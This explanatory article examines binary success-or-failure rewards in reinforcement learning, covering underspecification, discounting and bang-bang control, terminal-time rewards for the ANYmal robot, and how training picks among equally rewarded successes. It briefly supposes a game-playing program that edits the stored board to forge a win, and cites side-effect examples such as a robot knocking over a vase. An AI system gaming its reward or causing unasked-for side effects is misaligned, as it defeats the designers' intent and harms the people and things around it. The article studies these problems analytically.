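# Success-or-Failure Rewards and the Unspecified Way of Reaching a Goal

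## What does a success-or-failure reward say, and what does it leave out?

A success-or-failure reward is a training signal that is 1 if a learning system reaches a goal and 0 if it does not. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Engineers use such rewards for robots that must reach a place or grasp an object, for programs that play board games, and for language models that solve mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. These rewards are appealing largely because success is often easy to define, even when nobody could fully describe how to do the task well. The drawback is that the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the system reached it.

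Two robots cross the same room to the same spot. One sets off at full power and brakes so late that it stops with a jolt, while the other speeds up gradually and rolls to a halt. Both receive a reward of 1 because both reach the spot. The designer may much prefer the smooth crossing, perhaps because the robot carries soup, but the reward doesn't reflect that preference.

### The vocabulary of the crossing

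The *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, which here includes the robot's position and speed and the place of everything else in the room. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as the power it sends to its motors. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Most policies contain some randomness, so one policy can produce many trajectories.

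At each step t the robot receives a reward rₜ, and the *return* is the total over the trajectory:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is at most 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory tutorial describes the whole problem of reinforcement learning as finding a policy that maximizes the expected return.

If γ = 1 and the attempt ends on arrival, a success-or-failure reward reduces the return to

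R(τ) = 1 if τ reaches the goal, and 0 otherwise.

When a reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its average is the frequency of success. So, as *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out for tasks such as putting a key into a keyhole, the expected return from a given starting state is the probability of reaching the goal in the time allowed. A designer who trains on this reward is asking only for the highest possible chance of reaching the goal. If the jolting policy and the smooth policy both succeed 99% of the time, they score the same, and if the jolting policy's rate rises to 99.1%, it scores higher, however much people would prefer the smooth ride.

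A success-or-failure reward can treat all successful routes equally, but small changes in how it is defined can make it favor faster ones. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, write the binary reward with two constants, one for any state close enough to the goal and another for all other states. If the attempt ends on arrival, using 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 subtracts a point for each additional step on the way, so quicker attempts score higher. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, call a task with −1 per step until arrival a minimum-time task, and recommend it when arriving as soon as possible is part of the goal. A discount factor γ below 1 also favors speed. A reward of 1 for arriving at step T is then worth γᵀ, so with γ = 0.99, arrival is worth about 0.61 at step 50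 and about 0.55 at step 60.

### Sparse is not the same as underspecified

People usually criticize success-or-failure rewards for being sparse. That criticism is often fair, but sparsity is a different problem from giving the two robots the same reward.

A *sparse reward* is zero at almost every step, so a system that never reaches the goal by chance has nothing to learn from. *Aquatic Navigation* (2024) explains that even when the system does receive a signal, it may struggle to work out which of its many actions contributed to it. Sparse rewards need not be binary. The one in *Aquatic Navigation* has three values, for reaching the goal, colliding and running out of time.

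Whether a reward is sparse in practice depends on the learner. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains models to solve puzzles by generating video, using a method that compares several attempts at the same puzzle. On mazes, the starting model already succeeded fairly often, and a 0/1 reward was enough to separate good attempts from bad ones. On FlowFree (join coloured dots with paths) and Sokoban (push boxes onto marked squares), it succeeded almost never, so nearly every attempt in a group scored 0 and there was nothing to compare. Vasan and colleagues similarly report that in robot learning, the rate at which the initial policy reaches the goal is a robust early indicator of whether training will work.

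Rewards therefore become less sparse as the learner improves, but all successes still get the same score. If anything, this starts to matter at that point, because a group of attempts that all score 1 offers no more to compare than a group that all score 0.

Each fault can occur without the other. Suppose an attempt consists of dialling four digits on a lock that only one of the 10,000 possible combinations opens. A learner that dials at random will rarely receive a 1, so the reward is very sparse. But there is only one way to succeed, so the designer could not have preferred a different one.

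Conversely, a reward can give plenty of feedback and still leave open how the goal is reached. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) sets out a sparse and a dense reward for each of several simulated robot tasks. In one task, a humanoid starts out lying down, and the sparse version gives it a reward of 1 when its centre of mass rises above 0.5 units. In the dense version, the reward is the height of the centre of mass, so the humanoid gets useful feedback all the way up. But a humanoid that rises steadily still earns the same dense reward as one that thrashes its arms about, provided that the centre of mass passes through the same heights.

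Sparse rewards and an unspecified way of reaching the goal are separate problems that need different fixes. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) addresses both for a type of robot that needs roundabout manoeuvres to line up with its goal. It handles sparsity by relabelling. After a failed attempt, the training procedure treats a state that the robot did reach as if it had been the goal, which turns the failure into a usable success. Relabelling adds no preference about how closely the robot may pass an obstacle, so the reward also includes penalties of −10 whenever the nearest obstacle is less than 0.05 m away and −100 for leaving a prescribed region.

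Some methods speed up learning by changing the reward while preserving the original goal. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) builds a new reward under the condition that every policy optimal under it was already optimal under the old one. This protects the goal, but the condition still allows the jolting robot's behaviour if that was optimal to begin with. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues accordingly treat expressing the desired behaviour and making it quick to learn as separate problems, though they want one family of rewards to solve both.

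### Under-, over- and misspecified

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, give an exact form to the idea that an objective leaves something out. They begin with a target behaviour, a trajectory τ that somebody wants to see, in a world where actions have no random effects. Their definitions then run as follows:

- An objective is correctly specified for τ if some optimal solution produces τ. Otherwise it is misspecified.
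- A correctly specified objective is underspecified if other optimal solutions produce trajectories different from τ.
- An objective is overspecified if it does single out τ, but a smaller objective would have singled it out too. For a reward, size means the number of entries in the reward table that are not zero.

If the target is the smooth crossing and γ = 1, the success-or-failure reward is correctly specified, since the smooth crossing is optimal. It is also badly underspecified, since the jolting crossing and a crossing that loops three times round the table are optimal too. A designer could instead overspecify the reward by rewarding the robot for each of forty floor tiles along the desired path when rewarding it for three of them would have determined the same path. Rani and colleagues associate underspecification with unexpected behaviour, and overspecification with the loss of solutions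 that the designer had not thought of.

If γ is instead below 1 and the smooth crossing takes a second longer, it is no longer optimal. The reward has then gone from underspecified to misspecified for that target, although the designer has not changed the goal.

Correct specification is a weak property by itself. Rani and colleagues use a reward of zero everywhere in one of their proofs. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so it counts as correctly specified for any behaviour that a policy can produce.

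The definition of underspecification counts every tie. A crossing two centimetres further to the left is a different trajectory, so practically any reward for a robot moving through continuous space is underspecified by this definition. This does little harm in the small worlds that Rani and colleagues study, which have six or seven true-or-false facts each. It would make the term nearly useless for a real robot, because a tie matters only if somebody would prefer one of the tied behaviours to another.

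Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Expectation Alignment* offers one way to draw that line. It represents what a person expects as limits on how often the system visits certain states. "Never break the vase" becomes a frequency of zero for all states in which the vase is broken. A reward is at fault if at least one policy that is optimal for the robot violates any of these limits. Two centimetres to the left violates none of them, so the tie is harmless, but the reward is at fault if an optimal policy breaks the vase.

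Mechergui and Sreedharan call any such reward misspecified, even if other optimal policies would have satisfied everybody. It seems better to distinguish underspecified rewards from misspecified ones. A reward is *underspecified* if behaviours that the designer would rank differently are equally optimal, and *misspecified* if its optimal behaviour is not what the designer wanted. The outcome may still be fine when a reward is underspecified. OpenAI notes that when several actions share the highest value, all of them are optimal and an optimal policy may choose among them at random. More thorough training on a misspecified reward, however, only makes the unwanted behaviour more consistent.

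### What two successes can differ in

Time is the most obvious omission. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a toy car that receives 10 close to its goal, −1 close to an obstacle and 0 everywhere else. The designer also wanted the car to arrive as quickly as possible, but not by just any means, and the reward includes neither preference. If the attempt ends on arrival and rewards are not discounted, a car that first circles for an hour receives the same 10 as one that arrives quickly.

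The two robots in the room differ in how smoothly they move. Engineers commonly measure roughness by *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Neither jerk nor energy use affects a reward that depends only on where the robot ends up. In one task from *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, a simulated runner called the half-cheetah earns 1 for getting past a line 5 units away, however much energy its gait uses.

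A success-or-failure reward can also leave out the safety margin. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. The distance to the person, the distance to the laptop and how upright the cup stays all matter. When the arm carries a kitchen utensil instead, it also matters whether the utensil points at the person. In the paper, human teachers leave gaps because they cannot attend to everything while they demonstrate a task. A 0/1 reward for delivering the cup would omit all of these features.

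Of the things a success-or-failure reward leaves out, side effects have the longest literature in AI safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, they argue, the robot will probably knock over the vase. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" about the rest, and then even a tiny advantage for the task can justify a major disruption. The vase is a case of underspecification if going around it earns the same reward as knocking it over, but of misspecification if the detour takes longer and the reward favors speed, because breaking the vase then earns more.

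*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the example into a small test environment in which a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down to a place where it cannot move it back. On the longer route, which the designers want, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still undo the move. The agent earns its reward for reaching the goal, regardless of where the box ends up.

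Amodei and colleagues point out that a penalty for breaking vases would not cover the other things a robot could damage, from electrical sockets to the walls of the room, and that listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Banning all side effects would not work well either, because some are worse than others and the robot cannot avoid them all. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) classifies side effects by how severe they are and whether they can be avoided, and mentions a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. artint.info's *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, notes that a delivery robot should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants. Designers also leave out problems that never occur to them. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot that jumps onto the table, which a person may not think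 to forbid because they believe it impossible.

The reward also doesn't specify which means are allowed. In lecture slides from UT Austin, a program that plays a board game gets 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, and its possible actions are the legal moves. Because the program can't make illegal moves, the reward doesn't need to rule out cheating. But if the program could also edit the file that stores the board, for example, it would get the same 1 for a forged win as for an honest one.

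Last, a reward of 1 doesn't show whether success came from skill or luck. Pure luck usually becomes apparent over many attempts, because a guesser's average falls to the true rate of lucky guesses. A bad rule that happens to work throughout training stays hidden. If a lamp always stands beside the goal in the training room, one robot may learn to recognise the goal's location while another learns to drive towards the lamp. Both get the same reward on every attempt until somebody moves the lamp.

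This differs from a reward given by mistake. Lin and colleagues corrupted the rewards in a reaching task for a robot arm. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes were counted as failures, but its performance fell sharply as more of its failures were counted as successes. A more accurate success detector would fix these mistakes, but it wouldn't help with the robot that follows the lamp, because that robot does reach its goal in the training room.

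## Why does a robot rewarded only for arriving accelerate hard and brake late?

A jolting drive and a smooth one both earn a reward of 1 for arriving, yet learned controllers often run their motors at the limit. One common cause is that the training setup also favours speed, through a discount factor or a penalty per step. The fastest way to cover a distance and stop at the end is to accelerate at full power, then brake as hard as possible.

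### Ten metres, driven two ways

Suppose a robot has to travel 10 m in a straight line, starting and ending at rest, and its motors can speed it up or slow it down by at most 2 m/s². The fastest way is to accelerate as hard as possible for the first 5 m and brake as hard as possible for the last 5 m, which takes 4.47 s.

One example of a gentle drive is a minimum-jerk motion, which has the least total squared jerk of any motion that covers the distance in the same time. Its acceleration rises gradually from zero, crosses zero halfway, when braking begins, and gradually returns to zero at the end. If the acceleration peaks at 1 m/s², the drive takes 7.60 s.

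The designer allows 10 s, and the robot chooses an action every 0.1 s. The table shows the return of each drive under three versions of the reward. It also includes a minimum-jerk drive whose acceleration peaks at the full 2 m/s².

| Drive | Time | Steps | 1 on arrival, γ = 1 | 1 on arrival, γ = 0.99 | −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full throttle, full brake | 4.47 s | 45 | 1 | 0.636 | −45 |
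| Minimum jerk, peak 2 m/s² | 5.37 s | 54 | 1 | 0.581 | −54 |
| Minimum jerk, peak 1 m/s² | 7.60 s | 76 | 1 | 0.466 | −76 |

Without a discount, all three drives score the same. With γ = 0.99 or a penalty per step, the roughest drive scores highest. The robot in the middle row uses its full strength but still scores lower, because changing its acceleration gradually takes time.

Discounting can also favor a faster policy that fails more often. If a policy succeeds with probability p and arrives at step T, its expected return is p·γᵀ. Even if the gentle drive never fails, the rough drive has a higher expected return when its p is above 0.466/0.636, or about 0.73. *C-Learning* (2020) treats this discounted return as a trade-off between speed and reliability, with γ setting the balance.

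A γ closer to 1 favours reliability over speed. At 0.999, the rough drive has the higher expected return only if it fails less than about 3% of the time, and at 0.9999, less than about 0.3%. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a general result for tasks with a time limit and a binary reward at the end. If γ is close enough to 1, the best policy maximizes the chance of success and, among policies that do this, takes the fewest steps. So with a very mild discount, the robot won't accept a lower chance of success to arrive sooner, but it will still choose the faster of two equally reliable drives.

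With a reward of −1 per step, which behavior scores best depends on how long a failed attempt lasts. If it lasts until the deadline, it scores −100, and the rough drive can fail on more than half of its attempts and still average a higher score than the gentle one. If a crash ends the attempt after ten steps, it scores −10, which is better than arriving by any of the three drives.

### Why designers add time pressure

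Some designers do want speed. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes two cases in which a discount is part of the task. A reward may be worth less the later it comes, or the task may have a fixed chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. In the second case, γ = 0.99 means a 1% chance every tenth of a second that something, such as a power cut, stops the robot. The robot then finishes the rough drive 64% of the time and the gentle one 47% of the time, so hurrying makes sense.

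Often, though, designers use a discount for technical reasons. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, explain that their training algorithm needs a discount factor below 1 to be stable. A per-step penalty can also have a technical purpose. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) compares a reward given only at the goal with a penalty of −1 per step in MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a car has to get out of a valley. It notes that the penalty provides a learning signal on every transition. A designer who adopts the penalty because the original reward was too sparse also introduces a preference for speed.

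The reward for arriving is therefore the same however the robot drives, but the discount and the step cost both reduce the return as the trip gets longer. Neither depends directly on throttle or braking. The robot accelerates hard and brakes late because, given the physics of the task, that gets it there soonest.

### From saving time to using only the extremes

On a graph of speed against time, the distance travelled is the area under the curve, and the acceleration limit caps how steeply the curve can rise or fall. Over 4.47 s, the steepest possible rise and fall form a triangle with an area of 10 m. Any gentler curve that starts and ends at zero in the same time lies inside that triangle, so the robot falls short.

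*Pontryagin's maximum principle*, a theorem of optimal control theory, gives the same answer by a method that also works for more complicated machines. It assigns a price to each part of the state, which measures how much a little more of it would improve the final score. Write x for the robot's position, v for its speed, a for its acceleration, and p₁ and p₂ for the prices of position and speed. If each second costs one point, the quantity to look at is

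H = −1 + p₁v + p₂a

According to the theorem, the best action at each moment is the one that maximizes H. Only the last term of H contains a, and it is linear in a, so the maximum lies at one end of the allowed range. The robot should accelerate at +2 m/s² when p₂ is positive and at −2 m/s² when p₂ is negative. A control rule that uses only the extreme actions is called *bang-bang control*.

The values p₁ and p₂ also explain the late braking. In this problem p₁ stays constant and p₂, the value of extra speed, changes at a steady rate, so p₂ can cross zero only once. It is positive early in the drive, when extra speed saves time, and negative near the goal, where the robot would have to get rid of any extra speed. The robot therefore switches from throttle to brake once, exactly halfway, and would overshoot if it switched any later.

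If there is no discount or step cost and plenty of time before the deadline, extra speed doesn't increase the reward, because the robot will arrive anyway. Then p₂ is zero and every acceleration satisfies the condition, which is the same tie as in the table.

### Three costs, three styles of driving

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, use the maximum principle to explain why trained systems so often prefer the limits of their action range. They consider a machine that collects a reward r(s) for its state and pays a cost c(a) for its action, where a lies between −1 and 1 and has a proportional effect on the motion. If σ is the price of a push in the positive direction, the best action is whichever makes σa − c(a) largest. The result depends on the form of the cost:

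- With no action cost, the best action is 1 if σ is positive and −1 if σ is negative. This is bang-bang control.
- With a cost of |a|, as when fuel use is proportional to thrust, the best action is 0 unless σ is above 1 or below −1, in which case it is the corresponding extreme. This is bang-off-bang control.
- With a cost of a², which resembles an energy cost, the best action is generally an intermediate one. Maximizing σa − a² gives a = σ/2, and the action reaches its limit only if |σ| is at least 2.

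Suppose the robot must take exactly 10 s to travel its 10 m and only the action cost matters. With a cost on |a|, it applies full throttle for about half a second, coasts at just over 1 m/s and then brakes fully for another half second. With a cost on a², its acceleration falls in a straight line from 0.6 to −0.6 m/s², so it always uses less than a third of the available force. But its acceleration still jumps from 0 to 0.6 m/s² at the start, so a designer who cares about jolts also has to penalize changes in the action.

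These derivations assume continuous time and motion without random disturbances. Seyde and colleagues note that the principle doesn't carry over directly to a system that acts in discrete steps, but they find that the steps in common benchmarks are short enough for it to be a good approximation. The principle also doesn't determine the action in special cases where σ stays at zero for a while.

### What happened in the Control Suite

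Seyde and colleagues tested how much the intermediate actions matter in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that includes a pole on a cart, a running cheetah, a dog and a humanoid. A standard policy draws each action from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, so it can choose any value in the range. They replaced it with a policy that could choose only the minimum or maximum for each motor. They made this change in four learning algorithms that work quite differently. DreamerV2 learns from images, while SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), MPO (Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization) and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) receive the state directly.

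On most of the eight tasks, the two-action policies did about as well as the ordinary ones, but SAC did worse with two actions on the cart-and-pole tasks, and DreamerV2 did worse on a task in which a finger spins an object. Two-action policies also lost points on tasks that already penalized actions. On one such task they swung the pole up and balanced it, but kept incurring the penalty because they couldn't make small corrections.

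The ordinary policies also used extreme actions heavily. When Seyde and colleagues sorted the actions of trained MPO policies into 11 bins, most actions for the finger, walker and quadruped fell in the outermost bins, although the policies could output any value in between. On the cart-and-pole task with an action penalty, the ordinary policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up, then actions near zero to hold it there.

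Two-action policies might have performed as well as ordinary ones only because they explored better during training. To check this, Seyde and colleagues trained two-action policies to imitate ordinary policies that were already trained. The imitators performed well on every task except the humanoid, which suggests that the ordinary policies were already close to bang-bang control and that the remaining differences had little effect on the score. Two-action policies were also about as robust to sensor noise, delays and changes in friction, possibly because a heavy body smooths out abrupt changes in force, making its motion less abrupt than the commands.

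Most of these tasks give a graded reward at every step, so the experiments are mainly evidence about rewards that do not penalise actions, whether or not those rewards are binary. They also took place in simulation, where motors do not wear out. Seyde and colleagues warn that the same behaviour can damage real machines.

### The price of penalizing effort

A designer can discourage this by adding a penalty for large actions to the reward. Seyde and colleagues found that such penalties made the motion gentler but could prevent learning altogether when rewards were sparse.

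They made sparse versions of three tasks, including one in which a two-legged walker received no reward until it walked reasonably well, and then added a penalty proportional to the square of the action's size. The ordinary policies ended with a return of about zero. A policy that has never found the reward can still improve its score by moving less, and once it hardly moves, it is unlikely to find the reward. The two-action policies solved the same tasks. Every action available to them carried the same penalty, so they could not improve their score by choosing a smaller one.

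The same problem can occur even when the penalty doesn't change the best possible behaviour. In MysteryPath, a game in which an agent falls if it steps off the path, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) adds a small penalty for each such step, which a perfect player never incurs. Yet every type of network tested ended with a success rate of 0.00, because the agents stayed until time ran out on squares they had learned were safe. When the experimenters added a bonus for exploring, two of the networks returned to success rates of 0.55 to 0.60.

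One solution is to introduce the penalties gradually. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) trains legged robots to explore mazes with penalties that grow as the robot covers more of the maze. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the available actions. Its system starts with only the two extremes for each motor, which makes it explore widely, and later adds intermediate values until it has nine. Combined with action penalties, this produced noticeably smoother control with little loss of performance on the original task. When the actions set a robot arm's velocity directly, the arm's inertia no longer smoothed the commands, and the system performed well only after it added intermediate values.

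### Not every extreme action comes from the reward

Newer experiments confirm that bang-bang control can emerge without anyone imposing it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers a Novel Control Algorithm for Mitigating Flow-Induced Vibrations* (2026), a controller for two motors first tried commands across the whole range from −1 to 1 but ended up alternating almost entirely between the two limits.

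Two actions per motor look less impressive as a general recipe than they did in 2021. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) compares two-action MPO with SGQN, which allows up to nine values per motor, on eight Control Suite tasks. Two-action MPO was best on both walker tasks, with 738 points against 713 for running. It was roughly level on two reaching tasks and clearly behind on the other four, with 648 against 788 for the cheetah and 485 against 715 for a swimming fish. Because the two methods are different algorithms, these gaps don't measure the effect of the extra actions alone.

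A learning algorithm can also produce extreme actions that the reward does not encourage. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk, always with the same reward. Many algorithms add a small bonus for randomness, or entropy, to keep the system exploring. In this setup, the policy first draws a number from an unbounded bell curve, then squashes it into the range a muscle can accept.

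When He and colleagues gave a bonus for randomness measured before the squashing, 71% of actions were within 5% of a limit. The share was 30% with no bonus and 19% with a bonus for randomness measured after the squashing. The policy with the most extreme actions also had the lowest return of the three, so those actions weren't helping it earn reward. The share of extreme actions is therefore weak evidence about which actions earn the most reward, unless someone also checks how the policy scores without them.

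Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, reports an experiment very close to the 10 m example. A frictionless cart had to come to rest near a target with a reward of −1 per step, and the best possible policy was bang-bang control with one switch. Ordinary SAC reached an average return of −31.6, against −30.3 for the ideal controller, while using at least 90% of full thrust on only about a third of its steps. A policy can therefore get most of the benefit of speed without being fully bang-bang.

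Shamass then added a training term that pushed actions towards their limits. The cart used near-full thrust on 99% of steps and reached the target on 2% of attempts. It had learned to push as hard as possible but not when to switch from throttle to brake. This is a small study by one author, but the cart result held across ten training runs.

### A car that did not hurry

Training does not always find the best policy under a reward. In *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021) trained a simulated car with the same success-or-failure reward, ten actions per second and γ = 0.99 as in the 10 m example. The car averaged 10.5 km/h, barely above the 9 km/h needed to cover 100 m within the 40 s limit, although by the argument so far it should have raced.

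In theory, the car had a large incentive to go faster. At 20 km/h, the discounted reward for a 100 m drive would have been about five times as high if the car had stayed on the road. Agarwal and colleagues say that a sparse reward does not enforce speed, and suspect that a shorter time limit would have produced faster driving. Another likely factor is that they stopped training once the car could reach goals 100 m away, which took fewer than 600 attempts, so it had little opportunity to learn to arrive sooner. It did learn to cut the inside of corners, as a driver in a hurry would.

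### Paying at a fixed time instead

A designer who doesn't want speed can give the reward at a fixed time instead of on arrival. If the robot in the 10 m example receives its reward of 1 at the 10 s mark, provided it is standing at the goal, both drives return 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The discount still applies, but arriving early no longer brings the reward forward. The two drives are tied again, so even a slight penalty for rough motion makes the gentle one better.

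Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in roughly this way. In simulation, they gave it a target between 1 and 5 m away and 6 s to get there, and told it how much time was left. The task reward was zero for the first 5 s. During the last second it was

1 / (Tᵣ(1 + d²))

where d is the distance to the target and Tᵣ is the length of the reward period, here 1 s. The reward is graded by distance, so it isn't strictly a success-or-failure reward, but it shares the feature that matters here. It depends on where the robot ends up, and the robot can choose its own path, speed and gait.

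They compared this with two alternatives. One rewarded the robot for matching a commanded velocity, the usual method. The other gave the same distance reward at every step, so the robot did best by arriving as soon as possible. The table shows the hardest terrain each version crossed in simulation with a success rate of at least 95%.

| Terrain | Matching a velocity | Distance reward at every step | Distance reward in the last second |
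|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The robot rewarded only at the end learned to jump gaps, climb out of pits with the help of its knees and walk around obstacles. Having to match a commanded velocity hinders such manoeuvres, because a robot has to speed up before a jump and inevitably slows down after it. The velocity-matching robot trotted, while the robot rewarded only at the end developed an asymmetric three-phase gait that carried it diagonally and needed less motor torque at low speeds. The robot rewarded at every step was at least as efficient, but its motions were so aggressive that Rudin and colleagues did not try it on the real machine for fear of damage. They also hadn't tuned that version further, so the comparison may understate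 what it could do.

The robot was free to choose how it reached the goal, but the full reward also penalised joint acceleration, torque, collisions, abrupt changes of action and acceleration of the feet. Rudin and colleagues needed these penalties for the learned behaviour to work on a real robot. The penalties hardly conflicted with the task, because the robot could move gently and still arrive in time.

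The task reward was also too sparse to learn from at first. Training therefore began with an extra reward for moving towards the target, which was removed once the task reward reached half its maximum. If the reward period was too short, the robot learned to leap or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would make a real robot fall.

Discounting caused a different problem here. The robot couldn't get its reward sooner, but it could delay its penalties, which were larger when it walked. With the discount from the 10 m example, a penalty after 5 s counts only about 60% as much as the same penalty at the start. The robot therefore learned to wait until the last moment and then dash for the target. To stop this, Rudin and colleagues added another penalty for standing nearly still while more than half a metre from the target.

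Variants of this approach are still in use. *GLST* (2026), a navigation system for robots that visit several goals in turn, gives a task reward only in a certain time window and penalizes elapsed time, collisions, sideways motion and abrupt commands.

On the real ANYmal, the policies crossed a 0.6 m gap and climbed a 0.55 m box, though the climb needed an external motion-capture system to track the robot. Although the reward didn't call for it, each trained robot walked in only one direction relative to its body, turning around rather than stepping sideways or backwards. That direction varied randomly between training runs.

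## When every success scores the same, what decides which one is learned?

The reward did not specify a direction for ANYmal to walk in, yet each training run settled on one. Training likewise settles on one way of succeeding whenever several earn the same score. Unless a discount or step cost breaks the tie by favouring speed, which one the system learns depends on its initial tendencies, on how training updates it, and partly on luck.

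### Why the more common success pulls ahead

Suppose that 30% of a robot's first attempts to cross the room are rough successes, 10% are smooth successes and 60% are failures. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat these as three options, each with an adjustable score z called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

A *policy-gradient* method moves the scores in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. For a softmax policy, the gradient for option i is πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward, here 0.40.

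| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough success | 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Smooth success | 0.10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Failure | 0.60 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

Both successes beat the average by 0.60. But the gradient also depends on how often the robot does each one, so the score for the rough crossing rises three times as fast as the score for the other.

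At first the smooth crossing becomes more common too, because both kinds of success increase as failures decrease. If training takes very small steps along the exact gradient, the smooth crossing's share rises to just over 12% and then falls. By the time only 1% of attempts fail, 95% are rough crossings and 4% are smooth ones. Removing the failures alone would have left a ratio of 3 rough crossings to 1 smooth one, but training has raised it to 24 to 1. If the smooth crossing had been more common at the start, it would have taken over instead.

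Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a more general version of this for language models. If one correct solution is more likely than another, its lead is expected to grow with each update, and to grow faster the larger it gets. Even two equally likely solutions don't stay equal, because a finite batch of attempts usually contains more of one than the other, and the update reinforces whichever came up more. Lochab and colleagues compare this to drawing balls from an urn and then adding more of the colours drawn. In a small simulation that started with all correct answers equally likely, an arbitrary one came to dominate.

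A rare solution, with probability far below 1/K, will probably not appear in a batch of K attempts, so it gets no reinforcement while the others become more likely.

A real neural network doesn't store a separate score for each way of crossing a room, so an update that improves one crossing may change the others too. *RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. It describes policy-gradient training as repeatedly discarding failures and refitting the policy to the successes, and argues that under certain regularity conditions this leads to the optimal policy closest to the starting one. For the robot, that policy would choose the rough crossing 75% of the time and the smooth one 25%. Plain gradient steps on the three scores don't end at that split, so the conclusion must depend on conditions this simple case doesn't meet.

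### A penalty that preserves the original mix

For language models, the success-or-failure reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether an output is correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the fact that such a reward is the same for every correct output. A model that always gives the same correct answer therefore scores as well as one that varies its outputs among a thousand correct answers.

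Designers often add a penalty for departing from the *base model*, the model as it stands before reinforcement learning begins. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the base model gives output y the probability a(y) and the trained model gives it q(y), then

KL(q‖a) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/a(y))

This is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the trained model favours outputs that the base model rarely produced. With a weight β on the penalty, training maximizes

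expected reward − β·KL(q‖a)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best distribution, which is proportional to a(y)·exp(r(y)/β). With a binary reward, this multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, exp(1/β), and then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. The correct outputs therefore keep their original proportions.

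Dymetman illustrates this with a base model that has five possible outputs, the first three of which are correct. The table shows the formula applied to this model.

| Penalty weight | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 (wrong) | Output 5 (wrong) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.388 | 0.317 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 88% |
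| β = 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 99% |
| β → 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In every row, the correct outputs have the ratio 10:22:18. Dymetman calls the last row the *filtered model* and proves that, of all distributions that produce only correct outputs, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

The penalty therefore favours the ways of succeeding that the base model already tended to use. For the robot, it would keep three rough crossings for every smooth one. It would help the designer only if the system already tended to succeed in the preferred way.

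The same β can also have very different effects on different models. According to Dymetman, reaching 90% correct outputs takes a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

### When the model can't reproduce that mix

So far, we have assumed that the trained model can represent any distribution. A real language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its structure limits which distributions it can represent. If it can't represent the filtered model's distribution, training will produce a different one.

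Dymetman compares two policies by the difference in their scores, which equals the difference in their shares of correct outputs minus β times the difference in their KL divergences from the base model. As β shrinks, even a small advantage in correctness outweighs a large departure from it.

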